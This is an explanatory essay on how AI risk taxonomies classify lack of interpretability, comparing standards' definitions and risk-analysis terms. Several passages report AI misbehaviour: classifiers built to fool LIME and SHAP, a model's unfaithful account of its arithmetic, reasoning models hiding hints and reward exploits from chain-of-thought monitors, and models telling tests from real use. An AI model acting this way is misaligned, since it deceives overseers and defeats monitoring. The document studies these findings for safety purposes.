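# Lack of interpretability as a pre-deployment safety risk, and how AI risk taxonomies classify it

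## What AI risk taxonomies are and why neural networks are hard to understand

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm into categories and defines each one. The categories include leaks of private data, biased decisions, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Many taxonomies also have a category for opacity, which means that people cannot see or understand how a system works or why it acts as it does. Today's leading AI systems are unusually opaque because they run on neural networks, which get their behaviour from data and not from instructions that a programmer wrote.

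Opacity seems a little out of place in an AI risk taxonomy because a network that nobody can explain may still give good answers for years, whereas a leaked medical record harms someone. The reasons for including it depend partly on how people use taxonomies and partly on what makes neural networks so hard to understand.

### Who writes risk taxonomies, and for what

Engineers were making such lists long before AI. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, note that taxonomies of risk and harm underlie risk management in aerospace, defence and healthcare, where they support methods such as failure mode and effects analysis. In that method, an engineer works out how each part of a design could fail and how that failure would affect the whole. AI taxonomies follow the same practice of naming dangers in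 advance, but a neural network is harder to divide into parts that an engineer could examine this way.

Public bodies, companies and researchers have all written AI risk taxonomies. The survey by Abercrombie and colleagues includes taxonomies from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that wrote for policymakers; NIST, the US standards agency, which wrote for the AI community at large; Microsoft, which wrote for developers; and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which wrote for developers and project staff. Academics have added taxonomies specific to language models, speech generators, finance and health. Abercrombie and colleagues thought existing taxonomies neglected the general public, so they built their own from a public record of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, with nine top-level categories and 69 below them. They criticize existing taxonomies for reflecting their creators' goals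 and biases, a fair criticism that presumably applies to their own taxonomy too.

A taxonomy can also be built from existing rules. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), researchers read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers line by line, and extracted the risks named in them. They grouped the resulting 314 risks into 45 categories, then into 16 broader ones, then into four. Because every entry comes from a clause in some policy, anyone can compare two companies' rules with the taxonomy and see what each leaves out. At the time, more than ten of the 13 sets of company rules mentioned each of the main categories of computer security, while only six dealt explicitly with AI systems operating unsafely on their own. A related work, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), turned the same categories into a safety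 benchmark, a standard set of tests for models, so it does not test for risks missing from the taxonomy.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of entries from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks, is intended for wider use. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) recommend its categories to developers as a checklist for design reviews and to auditors as a structure for audits. They also hope regulators will use the entries to make vague legal terms such as "harm" and "high-risk AI systems" more specific.

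Risk categories already carry some legal weight, because including a risk on certain lists can oblige a developer to estimate it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's safety practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks including cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for all of these except manipulation, for which it is still developing an approach.

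A taxonomy entry is still limited evidence about a risk. The MIT repository, for example, does not record how likely or severe each risk is. Names can also mislead. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance. The lists are also incomplete, and the average framework in the MIT collection covers only eight of the 24 subdomains into which the researchers sort risks. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, warned in an interview for MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024) that people who consult one or two sources may think they have the full picture and still have significant blind spots. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the UN's advisory body on AI called a comprehensive list for all time a "fool's errand".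 One taxonomy may therefore include opacity and another omit it without either group having considered whether it belongs.

### Why a trained network is opaque

Programmers write the rules that an ordinary computer program follows. If a bank's software rejects every applicant who earns less than a set amount, an auditor can explain the rejections by finding the line of code that applies this rule.

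Neural networks come about differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describe a network as layers of small processing units. Researchers call the units neurons, after a loose resemblance to those in the brain. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple fixed function f. What it passes on is

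f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b)

where the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. In a language model, the words of a question enter as numbers, go through many layers of this arithmetic, and come out as scores for what the next word should be. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which adds a mechanism (attention) for drawing on the most relevant words, but that mechanism too runs on learned weights.

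The weights start out as random numbers. During training, an algorithm gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far off the output is. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and goes on to the next example. Training a leading model takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Along the way, the network forms internal patterns that no programmer specified. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image model, the first layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces.

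Training a neural network produces a very long list of numbers. Printed in 14-point type, a model with 200 billion of them would fill about 46 square miles of paper, enough to cover San Francisco (SBS, *City-Sized Minds*, 2026).

The list of weights is unreadable because its entries, unlike the lines of a telephone directory, mean nothing on their own. The effect of a single weight, such as 0.0213, depends on the numbers it multiplies, which depend in turn on the layers before it and on what the user typed. People wrote the code that runs the network and can read it, but it only contains instructions to multiply, add and pass results along, so it doesn't explain the model's behavior. A model that refuses to help make a weapon can run on exactly the same code as a model that complies. Failure mode and effects analysis also works poorly here, since no designer gave the network's parts their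 jobs.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have no idea, at a precise level, why it chooses certain words over others or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He quotes Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that when a model goes wrong, no error message points to the fault, and developers simply retrain it on different data. Goodfire's business is interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, and Anthropic also does a good deal of this research, so both have some interest in the problem looking large. But Bengio and colleagues, who write for governments, also report that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

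Outsiders often cannot access a company's weights or training data, which makes oversight difficult, but this secrecy is a separate problem from the lack of interpretability. The company has all of this information and is still not much better able to explain why the model gave one answer and not another. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same weights generate this text, so researchers need other methods to establish whether it matches the computation that led to the answer.

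Developers of an opaque model still know what data went in, what the training rewarded and how the model scores on tests. But they mostly cannot link the numbers inside it to a particular piece of behaviour. According to the technology news site TechSpot, some researchers have begun to study large models much as biologists study an unfamiliar organism, by observing behaviour, tracing signals inside the network and mapping regions by function.

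### From training to release

A model becomes opaque during training, but its opacity matters more as more people depend on the model. Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train a base model with broad knowledge, which takes huge amounts of data and computing power. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, and they alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Fourth, they combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, to make a system that people can use. Fifth, they deploy the system, either internally for the company's own use or externally for private customers or the public. Finally,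 they monitor and update it.

Companies now attach safety work to several of these points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps models in sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (roughly, whether they act as people intend) and monitors them closely. Misuse becomes possible at scale once models are deployed externally. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had argued that safety work should start even sooner. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through reward and penalty. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured,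 evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

Slattery and colleagues point out that developers often deploy, monitor, retrain and update a model in continuing cycles, which blurs the line between before and after deployment. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited use by staff revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards.

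Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant that answers questions, drafts documents and carries out small jobs on a user's computer. The assistant has passed every test the company set. It gives accurate answers, refuses dangerous requests and leaves alone the files that users put off limits. Staff have also used it for some weeks without complaint. Shortly before the public release, a board member asks whether the assistant refuses dangerous requests because they are dangerous, or because the test questions share some phrasing that real requests may lack. The engineers can produce the weights, the training data and many test scores, but they cannot answer the question.

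Most people would agree that something is wrong here, but the problem is hard to classify. The missing piece could be information about the data and design (which the company could choose to publish), an explanation of how the assistant reached a given answer, or an understanding of what the network computes. The assistant has hurt no one, but its opacity could be a danger in itself, a condition that lets other dangers go unnoticed, or the absence of a check that the company should have had. The timing is also unclear. The engineers have not understood the network since training, but any harm to the public will come after release, and a taxonomy that sorts risks by timing, as the MIT repository does, has to choose where to place the entry.

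## Transparency, explainability and interpretability told apart

The engineers in the example above had plenty of information about the assistant but could not tell the board member why it refuses dangerous requests. Three terms describe what is present or missing in such a case. Transparency is, roughly, the availability of information about a system. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give an account of how the system produced an output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what the system computes and what its outputs mean. Transparency and interpretability can occur separately, since a company can publish a great deal about a model that nobody understands or publish nothing about a model it understands well.

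Most standards bodies and researchers make some distinction of this kind, but they define it differently, and a few make none.

### What the standards bodies say

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, two of which are "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". NIST defines transparency as how much the people who interact with a system can find out about it and its outputs. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of AI systems' output "in the context of their designed functional purposes". According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what that means to the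 user.

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan. In NIST's scheme, transparency covers what happened, which is mostly a matter of records, such as which model the bank ran, on which data and with what result. Explainability covers how the model reached its decision, through the arithmetic that turned the applicant's details into a score. Interpretability covers why, in terms that matter to the applicant, perhaps that the score estimates the chance of default and that two missed payments raised it. In practice, explainability and interpretability overlap, because nobody can honestly say the missed payments raised the score without knowing something about the arithmetic.

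NIST's definition of interpretability is mainly about the person reading the output. The agency suggests that developers can often address a lack of interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which is much less work than understanding billions of weights. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of official documents from the EU, the US and the UK, criticises NIST's framework for giving only a coarse overview of its terms, with no detailed methods and no requirements for particular users. That criticism seems fair, and NIST is now revising the framework.

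The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a general AI vocabulary, standard 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), whose table of contents has headings for explainability and transparency but none for interpretability. According to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article by the French telecoms company Orange, the standard defines explainability as the ability to "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that people can understand. Transparency means that suitable information about the system is available to those with a stake in it. In standard 12792, ISO/IEC (2025) add that this kind of transparency is a property of the system, whereas an organisation is transparent if it communicates its own activities and decisions properly. They also accept that some information should stay private, including proprietary source code.

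The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the most careful of these documents, defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". ISO/IEC acknowledge that some circles call this property interpretability, and they decline to separate the two. They do define *intrinsic* interpretability, which a model has if it holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". In a note, they add that millions of parameters are not usually considered intelligible, even to someone with full access to them.

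TS 6254 also separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is one from which people can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, regardless of who has access to it. A commercial chatbot is usually both to its users, but only an opaque box to the company that trained it.

### Where the definitions conflict

Academic usage is even less settled. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long survey of the field, criticizes researchers for using interpretability and explainability interchangeably. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) deliberately treats them as synonyms, on the ground that both mean the ability to make an algorithm comprehensible, even though data scientists prefer one word and most policy documents the other. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which compares explanation research with the EU's AI Act,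 argues that they are distinct properties. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) also separates them, but treats explainability as the more general idea. The table compares the main usages.

| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Information is available ("what happened") | The mechanism is represented ("how") | The output has a meaning for its purpose ("why") |
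| ISO/IEC, 22989 | Suitable information is available to stakeholders | The system can express the main factors behind its results | No heading of its own |
| ISO/IEC, TS 6254 | Suitable information is communicated to stakeholders | An audience can comprehend the reasons for behaviour | Not separated from explainability, except for models intelligible in themselves |
| *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* | Openness to scrutiny, which includes the other two | The algorithm can be made comprehensible | A synonym of explainability |
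| *Bridging the Transparency Gap* | Broader than the properties of the algorithm | The system generates something in the form of an explanation | A skilled user can follow the system without an explanation |
| *Machine Reasoning Explainability* | Usage varies between narrow and broad | The system produces details or reasons that a person can make sense of | A person can assign meaning to its internal parts |

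Sources disagree about whether interpretability or explainability covers the question "why". NIST assigns it to interpretability. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, uses the ISO wording on explainability and describes it as answering "why". *What goes into an explanation?*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, also treats the "why" of a decision as a matter for explanation. A developer who reports that a system lacks explainability may therefore mean that nobody can describe its mechanism, or that nobody can give a customer a reason for its decision.

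The conflict over transparency has larger consequences. The 2019 survey defines a model as transparent if it is understandable by itself. On that definition, publishing all the weights of a large neural network does not make the model transparent. NIST and ISO would say that the company publishing them has become more transparent, since more information is available, although they would also want to know about training data, design choices and intended uses. According to *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, transparency means the same as interpretability if one looks only at the algorithm, but this reading is too narrow for a law like the AI Act, which also covers what providers must tell people.

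Definitions also differ on what an explanation must cover. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, found that some definitions require an account of a model's inner workings, while others require only reasons for its outputs. This difference matters more for a safety case than the choice of term, because an account of outputs may satisfy a customer but still leave an engineer unable to predict the model's future behavior.

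It is unclear whether an explanation must be true. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* calls a system explainable if its output comes with something that has "the syntactic form of an explanation", which a false explanation also has. In TS 6254, an explanation can express either a rationale, meaning causes that affected the decision, or a justification, meaning grounds that would have been sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected it. ISO and IEC note that an explanation for an end user can favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is sensible when telling a loan applicant what to change, but an auditor who took such an explanation for a description of the mechanism would be misled.

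A workshop convened to inform these standards had proposed a stricter definition of transparency, published by the AI Standards Hub, under which information must be "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable". Under the definition in TS 6254, information need only be "appropriate", so whoever decides what is appropriate also decides whether it must be faithful.

### Why a system is opaque, and what would help

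*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist of technology Jenna Burrell, gives what has become the standard explanation of why systems are opaque. Some opacity comes from secrecy, because a company or a state chooses to hide how a system works. Some comes from a lack of technical knowledge, because most people cannot read code. The rest comes from scale and complexity. A machine-learning system combines so many quantities at once that its workings don't match the way people reason, even when those people are experts with full access. Burrell showed this with a handwriting recogniser and a spam filter, neither of which was large by today's standards.

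Each cause has its own remedy. Disclosure removes secrecy, and where a trade secret deserves protection, a confidential audit can serve much of the same purpose. Education, plain-language summaries and independent experts acting for the public help with a lack of technical knowledge. These remedies do little about complexity, which requires either a simpler model or better ways to understand the complicated one. NIST's companion guidance, *Measure*, recommends a simpler model where possible and names decision trees, rule-based models and certain linear models as inherently explainable. But no one has built a decision tree that can write software or hold a conversation, so developers of general-purpose models have to rely on research into understanding complicated ones.

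In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished two families of meaning. The first is transparency in the narrow sense, the opposite of opacity in the model itself. A whole model is transparent, or "simulatable", if a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every step in reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Its training algorithm is transparent if one can prove, for example, that it will converge on a single solution. The second family is post-hoc interpretability, which covers anything people extract from a finished model to make sense of it, including verbal explanations, pictures and examples the model treats as similar.

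Lipton argues that simple kinds of model are not always easier to understand, contrary to common belief. A linear model only multiplies and adds, but with ten thousand inputs nobody can simulate it, and a small neural network may be easier to follow. His analysis also shows that post-hoc explanation is attractive because developers can keep a powerful model and explain it afterwards, but risky because nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what the model did.

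The philosopher Kathleen Creel divided transparency differently in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the system as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, with specific data on a specific machine. A scientist may know an algorithm and its code thoroughly and still get a wrong result because of a hardware fault, which only knowledge of the run would reveal.

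In Creel's terms, engineers working with a large language model lack functional transparency. They can read the code, and they can record every number in a given run if they are willing to store it all, but training produced the algorithm that matters, and nobody has written it down in a form that people can follow. More logs will not provide functional transparency, but they are useful for other purposes, such as finding out which version of a model deleted a file.

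### Public weights and a secret rule

Under TS 6254, a model whose weights anyone can download is no longer a closed box, but it is still opaque. In Burrell's terms, releasing the weights removes some of the secrecy but none of the complexity. If the company also publishes the training data and its test results, the model becomes about as transparent as it can be in NIST's sense, but the board member's question remains unanswered. Publication does help indirectly, by letting outside researchers study the model.

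Now consider the reverse, a simple rule that its owner keeps secret. Suppose a lender gives two points for every year in the applicant's current job, takes away three for every missed payment, and lends to anyone with more than four points. The rule is

score = 2 × years in job − 3 × missed payments

An applicant with five years in a job and two missed payments scores 10 − 6 = 4, and the lender refuses. With only one missed payment, the score would have been 7 and the lender would have agreed. Anyone who has the rule can work this out in a few seconds, so the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense. The applicant has only the refusal letter and can't see how the decision was made. The lender could fix this by disclosing the rule, whether by choice or under a binding order, without any interpretability research.

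The two systems look alike to a member of the public, who can't see the reasons for either one's output. The lender could disclose its system's reasons immediately, whereas the developer of the neural network might be willing to do the same but not know how.

### Fluent explanations that are wrong

A plausible explanation can be worse than none, because people stop looking for the real reason. Orange borrows an example from the researchers Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, in which a nightclub bouncer turns someone away and blames their clothes. The real reason may be discriminatory, but the excuse fits the decision. A company can do the same with software by building a second model that produces the same decision on respectable grounds, then presenting those grounds as the explanation.

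The deception can also get past LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate which inputs matter to a model by feeding it altered versions of a case and measuring how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that could detect these altered cases. The classifiers discriminated by race on real cases but not on the altered ones, so the tools could attribute racist decisions to harmless inputs.

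An explanation can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the six and the nine and carrying the one. Most likely, the model had learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and had separately learned to do arithmetic in whatever way worked. The researchers could compare this explanation with the computation, but nobody can yet do so in any detail for most outputs of most models.

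An explanation like this is a justification in ISO's sense, since carrying the one does lead to 95, but it isn't the rationale. NIST warns that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems. It recommends testing them before deployment, including for fidelity (whether they match what the system does) and resistance to manipulation. One rough test is to change the factor an explanation names. If the output stays the same, that factor probably wasn't the reason for it.

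### Written reasoning

The chains of thought that reasoning models write before they answer look more promising than explanations given afterwards. Later steps can draw on this text, so it may be part of the computation that produces the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether it is a complete record of that computation.

Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions in two versions, identical except that one contained a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, or a visual pattern that marked it. Others were things a developer would want to know about, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. If a model gave the hinted answer only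 when the hint was present, the researchers concluded that it had probably used the hint, and they corrected for changes expected by chance. They then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The reasoning usually did not mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. With the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on the harder of the two sets of questions, which is discouraging because people would most like to rely on the reasoning when questions are hard.

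The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This improved the acknowledgement rate at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a further experiment, they trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions. In most settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the exploitation.

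These results are easy to overgeneralise because the hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. The evaluation organisation METR repeated the experiment with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to reason at length to use a hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about work that a model can't do without writing than about small influences on its answer. The percentages also come from models from early 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently. Still, the experiments show that a model's visible reasoning can be incomplete.

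Under these definitions, written reasoning increases transparency, because people can read something that would otherwise be hidden. It also makes a system explainable under the definitions that require only comprehensible reasons. It does not by itself make the network interpretable, because the numbers that produced the text are as hard to read as before.

### One category for all of it

Some taxonomies put all of these problems into one category. The MIT repository has a subdomain called "Lack of transparency or interpretability", and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a scheme for auditors, has a top-level category called "Transparency and Explainability". There are reasonable arguments for this. NIST says that transparency, explainability and interpretability support each other, and secrecy makes complex systems even harder to understand by keeping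 outside researchers from studying them. Many of the documents that taxonomies draw on also use the terms interchangeably, so sorting their entries more finely would often require guessing.

However, such a broad category no longer indicates what anyone should do. It would include both the secret lending rule, which needs disclosure, and the published but incomprehensible network, which needs research. A developer could report progress on the category by publishing a long document about a model's data, tests and intended uses, without understanding the model any better. A rise in the number of entries would also be ambiguous, because it could reflect new worries about corporate secrecy or about neural networks, which would call for different laws.

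Misleading explanations fit the category even less well. A system that gives fluent but false explanations does not obviously lack transparency or explainability, at least under the looser definitions, so an auditor who relies on the category's name might pass it.

Splitting the category in two is one answer, but it might work equally well to record separately the mechanisms through which a risk arises, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues do. For leaks of personal data, they distinguish a model that repeats what a user has just entered from one that reproduces data memorised in training. They grade the second more strictly, with the worst rating starting at a 30% leak rate for memorised data and 60% for data the user supplied. An entry on opacity could likewise record whether the cause is secrecy, complexity or an unfaithful explanation. Auditors would then know whether to ask the company for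 documents, ask researchers to examine the model, or test the explanations the model already gives.

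## Whether opacity is a risk, a source of risk or a missing safeguard

An auditor who knows why a system is opaque may still not know whether to record its opacity as a harm, a source of harm, a condition that worsens other dangers, or a missing safeguard. Risk analysts have terms for all four, but they disagree about what some of the terms mean.

### The vocabulary of risk

*Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) gives seven definitions of risk, because the committee of the professional body that wrote it considered agreement on one set of definitions unrealistic. The simplest is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". A fuller one combines uncertainty about an activity's consequences with how severe they are for something people value. The glossary defines a risk source as an element that can lead to such consequences, alone or together with other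 elements. A hazard is a risk source whose possible consequences involve harm, meaning physical or psychological injury or damage.

The committee distinguishes risk from the various ways of measuring it. One of these is a product:

expected damage = P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × expected damage, given both

Another describes a risk by its consequences C′, a measure Q of how uncertain they are (usually a probability), and the background knowledge K that supports both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is.

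ISO's general standard, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. It defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk.

Risk has a narrower meaning in product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), known as 23894, warns that the differing definitions of "risk" often confuse people trying to follow a standard.

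### The assistant's chain from hazard to harm

In Guide 51, a hazard leads to harm through a hazardous situation and a hazardous event. Suppose the board member in the earlier example was right to worry, and the assistant recognises dangerous requests partly by their phrasing.

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | It will answer some dangerous requests if the wording is unfamiliar |
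| Hazardous situation | People, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard | The company releases it, and anyone can send it requests |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | Someone asks in unusual wording how to make a toxic gas, and the assistant explains |
| Harm | Injury, or damage to property or the environment | The gas injures people |

Opacity is not one of the steps that lead to this harm. An assistant that refused dangerous requests because they were dangerous could be just as opaque, and nobody would breathe the gas. But the engineers do not know which of these two assistants they have built.

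Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Say the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the refusals depend on phrasing. If they do, there is a 50% chance that someone will get dangerous instructions and use them within a year, and this would injure ten people on average. The expected damage is

0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 injury a year

Now suppose a researcher finds a way to read the network and tells the company whether the flaw is there. If the company releases the assistant regardless, the expected number of injuries is still one, because the flaw would cause five injuries and has a 20% chance of existing. The expected number falls to zero only if the company acts on what the researcher finds, by repairing the flaw or cancelling the release when the flaw is there.

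Guide 51 also defines being safe as being protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", which fits AI awkwardly. The engineers could call the assistant safe until someone found the flaw, even though finding it would not change the assistant. This definition is presumably good enough for electric kettles, whose dangers engineers have known for a long time, but it lets the developer of a neural network benefit from being unable to inspect the model.

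The two cases suggest testing any account of what opacity is by comparing two assistants with the same weights, users and safeguards, so that they behave identically. Only one comes with an accurate description of its computation that people can understand. Any harm that only the other assistant causes is due to opacity.

### Reasons owed to people

On one view, opacity is a harm in itself, because people are owed reasons for decisions that affect them, and a system that nobody can explain leaves them without any. This view has some support in law. Galdon Clavell and colleagues tie their transparency category to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation of individual decisions.

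A related argument starts from informed consent, which traditionally requires explaining the risks to the person consenting. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* extends this to automated decisions. Users can't see how a system processes data, so they understand little about its risks and therefore lack the autonomy and control that transparency is supposed to give them.

Suppose an opaque model correctly turns down a loan application. An accurate explanation from the bank would not change the applicant's bank balance, but it would let her check the grounds for the decision and plan around them. People who consider opacity a harm in itself would say she was due that explanation even if she had no right of appeal and no wish to borrow again. That seems right for loans, welfare benefits and prison sentences, but much less so for an assistant's choice of words in a birthday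 card.

Whether the applicant's loss counts as harm depends on the definition used. It does not count under Guide 51, because it damages nobody's health or property. It can count under ISO 31000 if giving reasons is one of the bank's objectives, and under the Society for Risk Analysis definitions that cover anything people value.

However, the view gives little support to interpretability in particular. A lender who keeps a simple scoring rule secret wrongs the applicant in the same way as a lender whose network nobody understands. The board member is also asking what the assistant will do after release, not what reasons a user is owed.

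### A source of risk

Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, treat the degree of transparency and explainability as one of several sources of risk, along with security, hardware and task complexity. Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, use Guide 51's definition of risk. They drew up their list from research literature, compared it with existing rules and proposals for certifying AI, and then checked it against recent fatal accidents. They added hardware after this last check.

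The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, divides the risks of opacity by who lacks understanding. Users and other affected people may not get an adequate explanation of a decision. Developers, testers and certifiers may not understand the system's behaviour well enough to do their jobs. The catalogue's wording also treats opacity as a source of risk, since it refers to risks that arise when a system is not sufficiently comprehensible.

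The standard ISO/IEC 23894 also treats opacity as a source of risk. ANSI's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists "lack of transparency and explainability" among the standard's risk sources. The standard's agreement with Steimers and Schneider is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had compared their list with work in progress at the ISO/IEC subcommittee that produced the standard.

Steimers and Schneider write that a high level of explainability protects against unpredictable behaviour. In the test, though, the two assistants behave identically, and the only difference is that people can predict one of them. Explainability changes the behaviour itself only when a developer obtains it by switching to a simpler model, which changes more than opacity. They see advantages in simpler models, because people can check them and remove features that have no causal connection with the result,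 but add that such models often give correct answers less reliably. A developer who gains safety by switching should attribute the gain partly to people's understanding of the new model and partly to its behaviour, which may be better or worse than the old model's.

The harm that disappears in the test arose from someone's ignorance, as when a user trusts the assistant with a job it does badly or a tester approves a faulty model. This makes opacity a risk source, because the definition includes anything that contributes to a risk in combination with other things. But the definition is broad enough to include electricity and impatient users as well.

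### A condition that makes other risks worse

The international scientific reviews of AI safety treat opacity differently. The summary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) first covers dangers such as deepfakes, biased outputs, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. It then lists factors that make these risks difficult to address, one of which is that researchers cannot explain how general-purpose systems arrive at their outputs. A little later, it includes better understanding of models' inner workings among the technical approaches to reducing risk.

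The full reports that followed also have no heading for opacity in their chapters on risks. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and covers the technical challenges of managing them in a separate chapter. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues has the same arrangement. The omission from the 2025 edition is stronger evidence, because that edition covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition covers only risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright for that reason, so its omission of opacity proves little by itself.

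On this view, a risk assessment does not need a separate entry for opacity, because opacity changes the estimates for the other risks. Without it, cyberattacks, accidents and loss of control might all be less likely or easier to limit, but they would still be risks.

Whether opacity makes a risk worse depends on how risk is defined. Suppose engineers estimate that each of two assistants has a 1% chance per year of deleting a file it should have left alone. For the first assistant, the estimate rests only on test results. For the second, the engineers also know which part of the network checks permissions and how. Under Guide 51, the two carry the same risk because the probability and severity are the same. Under the scheme with C′, Q and K, the risks differ because K, the knowledge behind the estimate, is stronger for the second assistant.

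A director would reasonably want to know which of the two the company was about to release, even though the engineers could not say how many more files the opaque one would delete, and the answer might be none. Opacity therefore increases risk if risk includes uncertainty about the consequences. If risk means only the frequency and severity of harm, opacity increases it only when people's ignorance leads them to make worse decisions.

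Engineers cannot easily strengthen K by studying the network's components one at a time. Aven and colleagues call a system complex if knowing the functions and states of its components is not enough to build an accurate model for predicting it, which describes a large neural network fairly well. Test results can make up for some of this, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a good score supports an estimate less than it once did.

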